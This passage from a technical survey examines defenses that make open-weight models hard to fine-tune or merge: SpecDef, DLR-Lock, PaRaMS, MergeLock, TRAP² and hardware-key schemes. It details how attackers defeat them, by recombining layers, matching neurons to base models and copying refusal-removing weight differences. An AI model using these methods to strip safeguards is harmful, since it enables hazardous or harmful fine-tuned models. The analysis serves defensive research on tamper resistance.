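| 0.01 | 1.020 | 2.000 |
| 0.02 | 1.040 | 3.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.210 | 11.011 |
| 0.4 | 1.960 | 41.164 |

At a step size of 0.01, the rescaled network solves the task almost perfectly in one step, while the original barely moves. At 0.02, the rescaled network overshoots the target by as much as it fell short before the step. At 0.1 it overshoots badly, and a second step takes the output to about −71. An attacker who uses only 0.1 therefore fails, but one who also tries 0.01 does better than on the original network.

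This attacker can use a small step because changing $b$ alone solves the task. Real tasks require movement in many directions, and a step small enough for the steepest direction may be too small for the others. The condition number, which is the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest, measures this problem. Multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 raised it from 1 to 10,000, the fourth power of the scale factor.

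Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, prove that the condition number grows at least this fast when a developer rescales two adjacent matrices against each other. They rescaled pairs of 64-by-64 matrices by a factor of 100 and tested three learning rates. Plain gradient descent diverged at the two larger rates and stalled far above the best achievable loss at the smallest. Adam converged at all three, though more slowly than without the rescaling.

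Adam is less sensitive to rescaling because it moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. But a large enough $a$ still makes it fail, since moving $b$ by 0.1 changes the output by $0.1a$. With $a = 10$, a first Adam step of 0.1 takes the output from 1 to 2.02, which is nearly right. With $a = 1{,}000$ and $b = 0.001$, the same step takes it to 101. To make Adam fail, the developer needs a scale factor much larger than one divided by the learning rate.

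### How SpecDef inflates the weights

The idea of protecting weights from tampering predates the debate over open-weight language models. In 2019 and 2020, Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth worked on MimosaNet, a way to rewrite a trained network so that it gives the same answers but breaks if someone changes its weights slightly. They wanted to stop thieves from altering a stolen network and passing it off as their own.

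*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio et al., 2025) proposes a lock that would make an open-weight model too slow and unstable to train on any task. The paper compares the lock to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and music, which is often illegal to break even when doing so is easy.

The fuller version, SpecDef, dates from February 2026. It relies on the fact that any matrix $W$ amounts to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation, written $U\Sigma V^{\top}$. (Either rotation may include a reflection.) The stretch factors on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ are the singular values. The developer multiplies the largest few by a number $m$, which turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$, and then inserts an extra matrix $C$ that shrinks the same directions again:

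$$W' = U\tilde\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad C = U\,\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top},\qquad CW' = U\Sigma V^{\top} = W .$$

For example, if $W$ stretches one axis by a factor of 3 and leaves the other alone, multiplying the larger value by 1,000 gives stretches of 3,000 and 1. The extra matrix then shrinks the first axis by a factor of 1,000. The developer needs to add this matrix as a new layer because a nonlinear function usually comes before the next existing matrix, and in most current models that function does not pass a scale factor through unchanged.

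Rosati and colleagues suggest choosing $m$ based on the smallest learning rate at which the model learns. Many language models learn nothing below $10^{-6}$, so a developer could start with a multiplier of a million. An attacker who lowers the learning rate enough to avoid overshooting then takes steps too small to be useful. The procedure runs once, before release, and took under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

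The theory behind SpecDef connects singular values to curvature. Let $H$ be the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. Rosati and colleagues prove that its largest singular value satisfies a bound of the form

$$\sigma_1(H)\;\ge\;\sigma_r(A)\;\sigma_1(W')\;\sigma_s(B)\,\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2 ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ collect the contributions of the data and the other layers, and the cosines measure how well the directions of the three factors line up. If the cosines are not zero, raising $\sigma_1(W')$ raises the curvature without limit. In a toy three-layer network with a top singular value of 1,000 in its middle matrix, the bound averaged 309 and the true value 580.

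The argument that higher curvature makes training take longer is weaker. Rosati and colleagues use standard formulas in which the number of steps grows with curvature, but these formulas only give a number of steps that is enough to reach the target, and an attacker may need fewer. The two-weight network has a curvature of 100 and still reaches its target in one step. Most of the evidence for SpecDef is therefore experimental.

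### What happened under fine-tuning

For the main tests, Rosati and colleagues inflated 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen weight matrices, then fine-tuned with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam. In one test, they took a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned hazardous biology and retrained it on 1,020 WMDP questions until it scored above 60 percent on 255 others. In another, they trained a Llama model on harmful questions and answers until a classifier flagged more than 60 percent of its replies as harmful. In a third, they did the same to GPT-OSS-20B using low-rank adapters. They also stopped a run if the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, and counted that as a success for the defense because an attacker wants a working model.

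The table gives the average number of steps until a run stopped, over three random seeds. "All collapsed" means that perplexity doubled in every run, and "some collapsed" means that it doubled in at least one run but not all.

| Attack and learning rate | No change | $m = 1{,}000$ | $m = 10{,}000$ | $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, $10^{-6}$ | 120 | 176, some collapsed | 13, all collapsed | 10, all collapsed |
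| Biology, $10^{-5}$ | 26 | 16, all collapsed | 10, all collapsed | 10, all collapsed |
| Harmful answers, $10^{-6}$ | 293 | 33, some collapsed | 13, some collapsed | 10, all collapsed |
| Harmful answers, $10^{-5}$ | 63 | 13, some collapsed | 10, some collapsed | 10, all collapsed |
| GPT-OSS-20B, $10^{-4}$ | 580 | 16, some collapsed | 10, all collapsed | not reported |
| GPT-OSS-20B, $10^{-3}$ | 193 | 10, all collapsed | 10, all collapsed | not reported |

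The defense worked as intended on the biology test. With a multiplier of 10,000, every fine-tuning run at every learning rate collapsed almost immediately, and final scores were no better than guessing.

The results for harmful answers are less reassuring, because only the multiplier of a million stopped every run. A run could stop early only by collapsing or by passing the 60 percent mark, so wherever only some runs collapsed within a few steps, the others succeeded. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a multiplier of 10,000, at least one run in three produced a harmful model within 10 steps, while the unprotected model took 63. The harmful model may have lost some fluency, since its perplexity could have nearly doubled, but an attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best result.

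SpecDef barely changed ordinary performance. Even at a multiplier of one billion, no score on four general benchmarks moved by more than one point, and perplexity changed by 0.02. These tests did not cover weights stored at lower precision, which some users need to fit a model on a small machine. Rosati and colleagues tried lower precision as an attack and found that it immediately destabilized the model, so it would presumably do the same for those users.

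An informed attacker might switch to an optimizer that accounts for curvature. Rosati and colleagues tried three of these on the biology test. With Sophia, which estimates the curvature for each weight, every run collapsed at a multiplier of 1,000. With AdaHessian, which makes a similar estimate by another method, most runs collapsed at 1,000 and all did at 10,000. Muon, which evens out the singular values of each update so that no single direction dominates, did best. At its highest learning rate, it needed 316 steps on the unprotected model and only 140 at a multiplier of 1,000, with no collapses. At 100,000, all its runs collapsed.

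Muon's speedup is one of several cases in which moderate rescaling helped the attacker. The starkest case involves RepNoise, an older defense. At the lowest learning rate, a RepNoise model gave about 10 percent harmful replies after 2,597 steps of harmful fine-tuning. After Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000, the same attack raised harmful replies above 60 percent in 40 steps. With a multiplier of 2,500, it took 23 steps. No run collapsed at either multiplier. The team suspects that RepNoise works partly by flattening the loss and that the rescaling reverses this.

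Image models showed the same pattern, but with more noise. Fine-tuning an image model to restore nudity that its developers had removed led to about 311 detections of nudity without protection and about 420 with weak SpecDef on five layers, though results varied widely between runs. The count fell to zero with SpecDef on 25 or more layers and a multiplier of 10,000. A developer using SpecDef therefore has to set it well above the range where it helps the attacker, and the end of that range depends on the model, the task and the optimizer.

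### Multiplying the layers back together

SpecDef is easy to undo. The extra matrix $C$ sits directly beside the inflated matrix $W'$ with nothing nonlinear between them, so an attacker can multiply the two to recover the original $W$. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore do not call the method secure. The multiplication takes less work than the decomposition the developer used to build the two matrices, so undoing SpecDef should take no longer than the seconds it took to apply. The attacker also needs no secret key. The developer picks which layers to modify at random, but the extra layers are visible in the released model because an ordinary Llama has none.

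Sakamoto and colleagues argue that this weakness is general. If a developer multiplies one layer by a constant and divides its neighbor by the same constant, an attacker can compare the sizes of the layers and even them out. If the developer instead inserts an invertible matrix $A$ between two adjacent linear layers and its inverse beside it, the attacker can work from the product:

$$(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1) = W_2W_1 = U\Sigma V^{\top} = (U\Sigma^{1/2})(\Sigma^{1/2}V^{\top}).$$

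The last expression splits the product into two evenly scaled matrices and no longer contains $A$. The attacker doesn't need to know $A$ or the original weights. The resulting weights differ from the developer's originals, but the model computes the same function and trains without the handicap.

A developer might try to avoid this by using training to search for weights that are hard to fine-tune and that no simple formula can undo. Sakamoto and colleagues doubt that this can work, because the developer would be relying on gradient descent to find a place where gradient descent fails. They trained a network that recognizes handwritten digits to keep its outputs while raising its curvature, trying 29 settings of the balance between the two goals and three learning rates. No run came close to matching plain rescaling, which produces high curvature and leaves the outputs exactly unchanged.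 The experiment is tiny, but it points to a real dilemma, because an attacker can reverse any change the developer can write down, and other changes are hard for the developer to find.

Sakamoto and colleagues also criticize spectral deformation for depending on this kind of search. This criticism applies to the 2025 workshop version, which used an iterative algorithm. The 2026 construction computes the inflated weights directly and preserves the model's function by design, so only the objection about reversal applies to it.

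### What the limit theorem adds

Rosati and colleagues admit that SpecDef is reversible, and they also prove two results about every defense that slows convergence in this way. The first is that, if the data are bounded and the nonlinear parts of the network do not amplify their inputs too much, changing the weight matrices is the only way a developer can raise the curvature without limit. The second gives the attacker a method that works against any such change.

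Let $M$ be the largest singular value in a network of $n$ layers. An attacker can use SpecDef's method in reverse to reduce it to $M^{1/k}$, adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers. For example, the attacker can replace a matrix that stretches one direction by a million with three matrices that each stretch it by 100, because $100^3 = 1{,}000{,}000$. Together the three compute the same thing as the original matrix, but none of them stretches its input enough to make training collapse.

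The defender gains little by raising the multiplier, because the number of extra layers grows only with its logarithm. Rosati and colleagues checked this on the unlearned Llama model with one inflated layer and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$:

| Extra layers | $m = 10^5$ | $m = 10^6$ | $m = 10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| 1 | 130 steps | collapsed | collapsed |
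| 2 | 80 steps | 100 steps | collapsed |
| 3 | 30 steps | 30 steps | 30 steps |

The attack failed wherever the multiplier remaining in each layer works out to 1,000 or more, and succeeded wherever it works out to about 316 or less. Three extra layers cut a multiplier of one billion to 178 in each layer.

The attack takes more memory and compute when the developer inflates every layer, because even moderate increases compound from one layer to the next. Rosati and colleagues tried this on SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model whose refusals an attacker could normally remove in 10 steps. SpecDef enlarged the model to 876 million parameters. Undoing it with extra layers required a model roughly 4 times that size for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million. In the case they describe in most detail, the attacker's model had 4.99 billion parameters. Its memory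 use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

An attacker would need the extra layers only if they couldn't multiply the existing layers back together. Rosati and colleagues write that easier attacks are unlikely, because dividing a whole layer by a constant or lowering its precision makes the model unstable. This seems inconsistent with their own remark about combining the layers. The theorem gives a number of extra layers that is always enough, which sets an upper bound on the effort an attacker needs, but attacking SpecDef as published takes far less. The theorem would matter more for a scheme that hid where the compensation takes place. Rosati and colleagues think such a scheme may be possible but did not try to build one, since the extra-layer attack would defeat it anyway.

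Even at best, the protection is weak. A several-fold increase in model size is an obstacle for someone with a large model and one graphics card, but it would not stop a professional team.

### Rescaling queries and keys

The *Deep Ignorance* experiments from the first section show how much even a mild rescaling can change the outcome of a test. In that October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues trained on 1,173 WMDP biology questions and held back 100 for testing. The table gives the full results after 293 steps and the first check at which each of the three runs reached 60 percent on the training questions. The query factor $\alpha$ multiplies the queries and divides the keys.

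| Model | Query factor | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 100, 125, 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225, 225, 250 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150, 150, 175 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125, 125, 150 |

The held-out scores are the least certain of these results. With 100 questions, chance alone produces an error of about five points, so the remaining difference between 54 and 60 percent may be noise.

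A bigger limitation is that every run used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate, $2.5\times10^{-4}$. Rescaling changes the effective learning rate of the matrices it touches, so some of the slowdown may only mean that this rate no longer suited the rescaled model. Another experiment in the same paper shows how large this effect can be. It trained one matrix on top of a frozen small language model, with the matrix's input scaled by a factor $s$. At $s = 1$ the typical run reached its target accuracy in one step, at $s = 0.02$ it took 306 steps, and at $s = 0.015$ no run got there within 500. But the paper also shows that dividing the learning rate by $s^2$ cancels the effect exactly at any scale, so this kind of slowdown offers very little protection against an attacker who adjusts the learning rate.

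The query-key case is less extreme, because the attacker would need separate learning rates for the two kinds of matrix. Adam would partly compensate for the rescaling automatically, because a factor of 8 should change its updates only about eightfold, compared with 64-fold under plain gradient descent. Most attackers use Adam, but the paper did not test it on these models.

The same paper includes a comparison with some tuning of the learning rate. The team made BERT-Tiny, a very small text classifier, forget two news categories and measured how quickly it could relearn them at the best of three learning rates. It took 280 steps without rescaling and 25 with a query factor of 32. The test used only one random seed, and both versions did best at the highest rate tested, so an even higher rate might have helped the unrescaled model too. A language model with 14 million parameters took between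 865 and 1,825 steps to memorize a set of random pairs, across factors from 1/4 to 8 at one fixed learning rate.

O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply about the *Deep Ignorance* models. Their evidence comes from much longer attacks, of up to 10,000 steps, and 293 steps with another optimizer cannot overturn it. But the rescaling results mean that a claim of resistance also has to cover rescaled versions of the weights. An attacker who can rescale the weights in one pass will use whichever version trains fastest, so the developer has to measure the attack time on that version, which may train faster than both the released model and the original. Rescaling the released weights to slow an attacker down does not increase that attack time.

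### Making training expensive without rescaling

Because rescaling fails, Sakamoto and colleagues change the model's structure instead. Running a model takes less memory than training it, because a running model can discard each intermediate result after using it, while training needs those results again to compute the gradients. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces every feedforward part with a chain of thin layers that together have roughly as many weights as the original part. The main experiments use about 140 to 150 layers per chain. Ordinary use remains practical, but an attacker who fine-tunes the model has to store or recompute the results of every layer.

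The chain only approximates the original, so no exact formula converts it back. The approximation also reduces quality somewhat. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 40.3 to 36.8 percent. With specially written code, an 8-billion-parameter version took 1.22 times as long as the original to read long inputs and 2.35 times as long to read short ones.

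The team then fine-tuned the small model on Wikipedia text at four learning rates. The locked model diverged at the highest rate and never matched the unlocked model's best result. It needed at least 6.4 times as much compute to reach its own best result as the unlocked model needed to reach the same level. With ordinary, unoptimized code, it needed 109 times as much, but that figure includes slowness that a skilled attacker could remove. Low-rank adapters did not close the gap at any learning rate tried.

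An attacker can also train ordinary feedforward parts to imitate the chains. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much training as building the lock did. For their small model, that meant 500,000 training steps for the replacement parts and another 100,000 for the whole model. This takes much more computation than multiplying a few matrices, but one group could do it once and share the unlocked model.

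None of these experiments tested safeguard removal, where a sixfold increase matters much less than it does for teaching a model a new field. If removing an undefended model's safeguards takes 20 steps, removing them from the locked version would take the equivalent of about 130 ordinary steps. Directly editing the weights to suppress a refusal direction should still take little compute under both DLR-Lock and SpecDef, because it requires no gradients.

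## Does changing the weights stop edits being copied from other models?

Copying an edit from another model takes no training at all. Once somebody has altered a model so that it no longer refuses, they can subtract the original weights from the altered ones and publish the difference. Anyone can then add it to a related model. Researchers call such a difference a task vector. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is a shared starting model and $\theta_i$ a version fine-tuned on task $i$, the usual way to merge several versions is

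$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}},\qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\sum_i \tau_i ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the differences count. Subtracting a difference can remove a behavior, which the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a way to reduce bias. Safety training also leaves a difference of this kind. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) cites several teams that isolated it, in order to put safety back into models that had lost it.

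Copying edits this way works only if each position in the weights has the same role in both models. Take the two-neuron network from earlier, with $a = (5, 0)$, $b = (2, 1)$ and an output of 10. Adding $(-2, 0)$ to $b$ switches off the first neuron, and the output drops to 0. If the developer has swapped the neurons, $b$ is $(1, 2)$ and the same edit turns it into $(-1, 2)$. The output stays at 10 because the second neuron now produces it. More generally, adding an edit $\Delta$ to weights released in the form $SWT^{-1}$ has the same effect as adding $S^{-1}\Delta T$ to the original weights, rather than the intended $\Delta$.

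Merging is common, but merges make up a small share of the altered models shared publicly. According to *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), public sites host tens of thousands of merges. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories tied to safety removal on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Only 547 of them, about 4 percent, were merges. Another 3,471 held original altered models, some of which may also contain edits copied from another model. A further 8,164 held compressed copies of already altered models, which blocking merges would not prevent.

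Merging does not always damage a safeguard. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every pair from a pool of five ordinary task models, and the merged models still refused nearly all harmful requests. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), refusal carried over into every merge, partly because its task vector was four to five times larger in each layer than the competing one. Deliberate attacks are the greater danger. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) built models that passed as safe individually but became harmful once merged.

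### How PaRaMS moves a model away from its relatives

Schemes to prevent merging come from research on intellectual property. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) addresses free-riders who merge someone else's published specialized model into their own to gain its skill. Its method, PaRaMS, changes the weights in two steps without changing the model's answers.

The first step reorders the hidden neurons of every feedforward part. PaRaMS does not pick the order at random. It looks for the permutation $P$ that puts the weights as far as possible from those of the public base model. For a single matrix the squared distance is

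$$\|W_{\text{base}} - PW\|^2 = \|W_{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|W\|^2 - 2\,\langle W_{\text{base}},\, PW\rangle .$$

Reordering does not change the first two terms, so the developer only has to minimize the last one, the total similarity between paired neurons. This is an assignment problem, like giving each worker one job at the lowest total cost, and standard algorithms solve it exactly.

In the second step, the developer rescales each attention head using two lists of random factors drawn for that head. The first list multiplies the query coordinates and divides the matching key coordinates. The second list does the same for the values and the output matrix.

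Wei and colleagues first tested the method on image classifiers. They merged pairs of models trained on seven image tasks, and protecting one model in a pair lowered the merged model's accuracy by at least 65 points on both tasks. Their most informative experiment also included attackers who knew the method. They merged a small image transformer, ViT-B-32, fine-tuned to read house numbers in photos, with models for six other tasks.

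| Developer's protection | What the free-rider did | Accuracy after merging |
|---|---|---|
| None | Merged directly | 84.13% |
| PaRaMS | Merged directly | 7.12% |
| PaRaMS and dropout | Merged directly | 7.01% |
| PaRaMS | Undid the changes first | 80.32% |
| PaRaMS and dropout | Undid the changes first | 64.35% |
| PaRaMS and dropout | Distilled the model first | 82.27% |

The protection almost completely stops an attacker who is unaware of it, but it offers almost no protection against one who reverses it. Dropout here means setting a random 10 percent of the weights to zero, which makes the reversal less accurate. It also lowered the protected model's accuracy from 97.46 to 96.33 percent. In the last row, the attacker trained a fresh copy of the base model on the protected model's answers and merged that copy. Wei and colleagues consider this impractical because it costs more than training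 a new specialist. However, an attacker could use the same method against any scheme that leaves a model's answers intact.

They also tried PaRaMS on Llama 2 models that sort text by emotion or classify tweets, merging each with a Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. With fully fine-tuned models, accuracy after merging fell from 97.6 to 21.4 percent on emotions and from 95.3 to 35.8 percent on tweets. Only the scaling step applies to low-rank adapters, and with them accuracy fell to 52.7 percent on emotions and 61.2 percent on tweets. None of the Llama 2 tests included an attacker who tried to undo the changes.

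### Matching neurons to a public model

An attacker can undo the reordering by solving the developer's assignment problem with the sign reversed. The developer paired each neuron with an unlike neuron of the base model, so the attacker looks for the pairing with the greatest similarity. This works because fine-tuning barely changes the weights. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, found that the difference between fine-tuned and base weights was a hundredth to a thousandth of the size of the weights.

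Suppose two neurons of the base model have incoming weights $(4, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. Fine-tuning moves them to $(4.1, 0.9)$ and $(1.1, 3.1)$, and the developer releases them in swapped order. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The first released neuron has a similarity of 0.9998 with the second base neuron and 0.55 with the first, so it clearly matches the second.

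Guo and colleagues prove when the pairing must come out right. Let $\tau$ be the change from fine-tuning and $\delta$ the smallest distance between the base matrix and any reordering of itself. The correct order leaves a distance of $\|\tau\|$ to the base model, while every wrong order leaves at least $\delta - \|\tau\|$. The correct order therefore wins whenever

$$\|\tau\| < \tfrac12\,\delta .$$

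They write that practical fine-tuning satisfies this condition overwhelmingly, but the condition is harder to meet in a large model than that suggests. The value of $\delta$ depends only on the two most similar neurons, whereas $\|\tau\|$ adds up changes across the whole matrix. With 11,008 neurons of equal length pointing in unrelated directions, the total change must be below about 0.95 percent, which is at the upper end of what they measured. Two nearly identical neurons would violate the condition, but that would hardly help the developer, because confusing them does little harm and matching can succeed even when the condition fails.

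For attention, the attack uses ordinary least squares to find the matrix that best maps the released weights back onto the base weights. The theory is weaker here because the proof shows only that the error in the recovered weights is at most $\|\tau\|$. A method that returned the base weights, without anything the developer had added, would also meet that bound. The case for this half of the attack therefore depends on experiments.

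Those experiments are fairly convincing. On Qwen2-7B, a language model from Alibaba, merged models averaged 49.1 percent over three tasks without protection, 3.1 percent with PaRaMS, and 48.9 percent once the attacker had matched the weights. Matching also removed most of Dropout's protection, bringing the average back to 47.8 percent. The attacker ran the same procedure on every model without knowing which scheme, if any, the developer had used. If merging software routinely included this step, an attacker could therefore defeat the defense without knowing it was there.

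### When no unprotected relative is public

To use matching, an attacker needs an unprotected related model to compare with the protected one. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker has the base model, and the adaptive attack on PaRaMS relies on the same assumption. Attacks on some schemes that keep a key in protected hardware also depend on such a comparison. Could a developer defeat matching by never publishing an unprotected related model?

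Changing the weights often doesn't stop edits being copied, because many developers publish both a base model and a chat version made from it. If the developer transforms only the chat version, someone can work out the transformation by comparing it with the base model. Transforming both with different keys doesn't help much either. Copying an edit from one to the other requires only the relation between their coordinates, which can be found by matching the two released models. If both get the same key, their coordinates agree and edits can be copied as easily as before.

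Older versions may serve as references too, since developers cannot recall them. The card for the public merge *Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite-lorabilterated-8B* describes taking a weight difference made from Llama 3 to reduce refusals and adding it to a distilled relative of Llama 3.1. The merged model complied more in hypotheticals and role-play, but its basic safety seemed intact. This is one person's informal experiment, but it suggests that edits can partly transfer from relatives other than a model's exact base.

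A developer who trains a model from scratch and publishes only transformed weights is better protected against copied edits. The attacker could still try to match the model to one trained separately by someone else. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) did this for pairs of BERT models, which are small text models, that started from different random weights. It compared the models' activations instead of their weights, and matching the attention heads gave better merges than plain averaging. Matching unrelated large models well enough to copy a delicate edit is probably much harder, but the attacker may not need to do it. *Trans-LoRA* (2024) moves an adapter to a different base model by training a new adapter on synthetic data, so the two models' weights don't have to line up. The target models consistently performed better with the transferred adapters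 than without them.

A model without public relatives has no existing edits that would fit it. The first person to remove its safeguards will edit the weights as released, transformed or not, and the resulting weight difference will fit every later model fine-tuned from the same file. A transformation applied once, before release, therefore blocks edits from older relatives but does not stop new ones from spreading.

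### Denser mixing, dispersed weights and sensitivity to scale

Later schemes are designed to make the changes harder to reverse. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MergeLock, which alters the attention weights and leaves the feedforward neurons unchanged. It inserts one invertible matrix between queries and keys and another between values and outputs. Each is the product of a random matrix, a permutation and a set of scale factors. On one image model, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the query and key weights an average distance of 0.3 from the base model. PaRaMS raised this to 20.1 and MergeLock to 270.3.

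In their own test of an informed attacker, matching raised the score of PaRaMS-protected merges from 5.9 to 77.8 percent, close to the 78.1 percent of unprotected merges. It raised the score of MergeLock-protected merges only from 3.8 to 5.4 percent. But the attacker could search only among rotations, which cannot undo MergeLock's stretching. Guo and colleagues allowed any invertible matrix, and their attack defeated MergeLock as completely as matching had defeated PaRaMS.

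MergeLock also can't change the weights of current language models as freely as its derivation implies. Most recent language models use rotary position embeddings, which rule out dense mixing of queries and keys, though values and outputs can still be mixed this way. Wang and colleagues tested MergeLock on image transformers and Flan-T5, which don't use rotary embeddings.

*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeGuard, a method that does not preserve the model's function exactly. It first fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights, which spreads what the model has learned over more weights. It then selects weights outside the most critical layers and subtracts the fine-tuning change from them, which returns them to their base values at the strength used in the experiments. The abstract reports a performance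 loss of under 1.5 percent, but two of the eight image models lost more than 4 points.

MergeGuard lowered average accuracy after merging from 84.5 to 40.3 percent. Chen and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, neither of which matches the weights to the base model. One subtracts part of the protected weights after merging and brought accuracy back to 64.6 percent, which is no better than the untouched base model's 65.1. The other retrains while avoiding the direction of the defense, and it reached 51.8 percent.

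Guo and colleagues ran their matching attack on all of these schemes, including MergeBarrier and their own defense, ARF. MergeBarrier rotates the attention weights and replaces the feedforward part's nonlinear function with an approximation. ARF pushes the attention weights away from the base model during fine-tuning and then mixes them with invertible matrices. The table gives average accuracy on the protected model's task after merging on ViT-B/32.

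| Scheme | Merged directly | After matching to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | not applicable |
| PaRaMS | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| PaRaMS and dropout | 5.5% | 65.0% |
| MergeLock | 5.1% | 66.4% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| MergeGuard | 34.0% | 50.6% |
| ARF | 4.6% | 27.4% |

Combining schemes did not help, as the attacker still recovered 60.7 percent when PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier were used together. ARF held up best, but Guo and colleagues tested it only against the attack it was designed to stop. An attacker who compared activations instead of weights might do better, since ARF changes the weights but leaves the model's behavior nearly the same.

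A different idea comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*. When people average $N$ models, each task vector shrinks to $1/N$ of its size. Their method, TRAP², therefore trains an update $\Delta W$ that works at full size and fails at any other:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\; L(W_0 + \Delta W) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\neq 1}\big[\,w(s)\,L(W_0 + s\,\Delta W)\,\big].$$

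Here $W_0$ is the base model, $s$ is a random scale some distance from 1, $\lambda$ balances the two goals and $w(s)$ gives more weight to small scales. The scheme contains no hidden permutation or rotation for an attacker to find. It also works for developers who publish only an adapter. PaRaMS had almost no effect in that setting, and merging eight adapters gave 48.3 percent with or without it. With TRAP² the figure was 23.1 percent, below the 42.5 percent of the base model alone, even though whoever merged the adapters could try many scales and keep the best.

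Jang and colleagues also tested attackers who had data for the tasks. Fine-tuning the merged model brought it to 45.5 percent with TRAP² and 56.9 percent without it. The strongest recovery method, which learns the merging coefficients by distillation, reached 49.2 percent with TRAP² and 73.8 percent without it. TRAP² therefore still gave some protection, but nobody seems to have published an independent attack on it yet. Most of the tests used image models, though the team reports a similar collapse for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems.

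### From protecting a skill to protecting a safeguard

No one seems to have published a test of whether any of these schemes stops a merged change from removing a safeguard. Wang and colleagues name merging in a harmful model as a threat, and Jang and colleagues cite bypassed safety training as one reason for their work, but both groups measured only skills. Research on tamper resistance has also mostly left out merging because, as Casper and colleagues note, it has concentrated on fine-tuning.

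The figures for skills do not carry over directly, because the protected model plays a different part. A free-rider wants to take something out of it, whereas someone removing a safeguard wants to put something in. In the free-rider's case, the merging formula gives

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda(\theta' - \theta_{\text{base}}) + \dots = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta' + \dots,$$

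where $\theta'$ stands for the protected weights. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the result is 70 percent base model in the old order and 30 percent protected model in the new one. It is hardly surprising that such a mixture cannot read house numbers.

Someone removing a safeguard can instead add the borrowed difference directly to $\theta'$. This keeps the released weights intact and adds a misaligned change perhaps a hundredth of their size. The model would probably keep working and keep refusing. The safeguard would then have held, but the attacker would still have a working model and could match the weights and try again. TRAP² would offer even less protection, because the developer's own update stays at full size, the only scale at which the method trains it to work.

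Some edits would survive PaRaMS and MergeLock without any matching, because both schemes leave the residual stream in its original coordinates. For example, a refusal direction saved from a related, unprotected model should still work on the protected one. An attacker whose copied edit fails can also make a new one by fine-tuning the released model.

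## Does keeping a key in protected hardware help?

Every scheme so far gives the attacker a complete, working model, which they can fine-tune without the key. A developer can avoid this by releasing weights that give wrong answers on their own and keeping the missing information in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the device's owner cannot read. Researchers have broken most versions that add little computation by recovering the original weights. Putting the whole model inside protected hardware looks more promising, but users lose much of the freedom of an open release.

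### Dividing the work with a graphics card

These schemes come from companies that want to run valuable models on customers' own devices without letting the customers copy them. The simplest design would run the whole model in the TEE, but the TEEs in ordinary processors are slow and have little memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) puts the protected memory of TrustZone, a TEE in Arm chips, at 16 to 64 megabytes. One matrix from a layer of Llama 3 8B takes 224 megabytes in the number format these schemes use. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, entirely inside Intel's SGX. Each input took 23.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds when an ordinary graphics card did the large multiplications with unprotected weights.

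Designers therefore split the work between the graphics card and the trusted execution environment (TEE). The graphics card holds scrambled weights and does the multiplications. The TEE holds the key, unscrambles the result of each multiplication, and computes less demanding steps such as normalization before sending the next input to the graphics card. Someone who copies only what is on the graphics card gets a broken model, but the device's owner can watch everything that enters and leaves the TEE.

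The split pays off only if restoring a result takes much less work than the multiplication itself. Let $X$ be the input to a layer and $W$ its secret weights. The developer adds a mask $R$ and multiplies by an invertible matrix $T$, so that

$$XW = (X\tilde W)\,T^{-1} - XR,\qquad\text{where}\quad \tilde W = (W+R)\,T.$$

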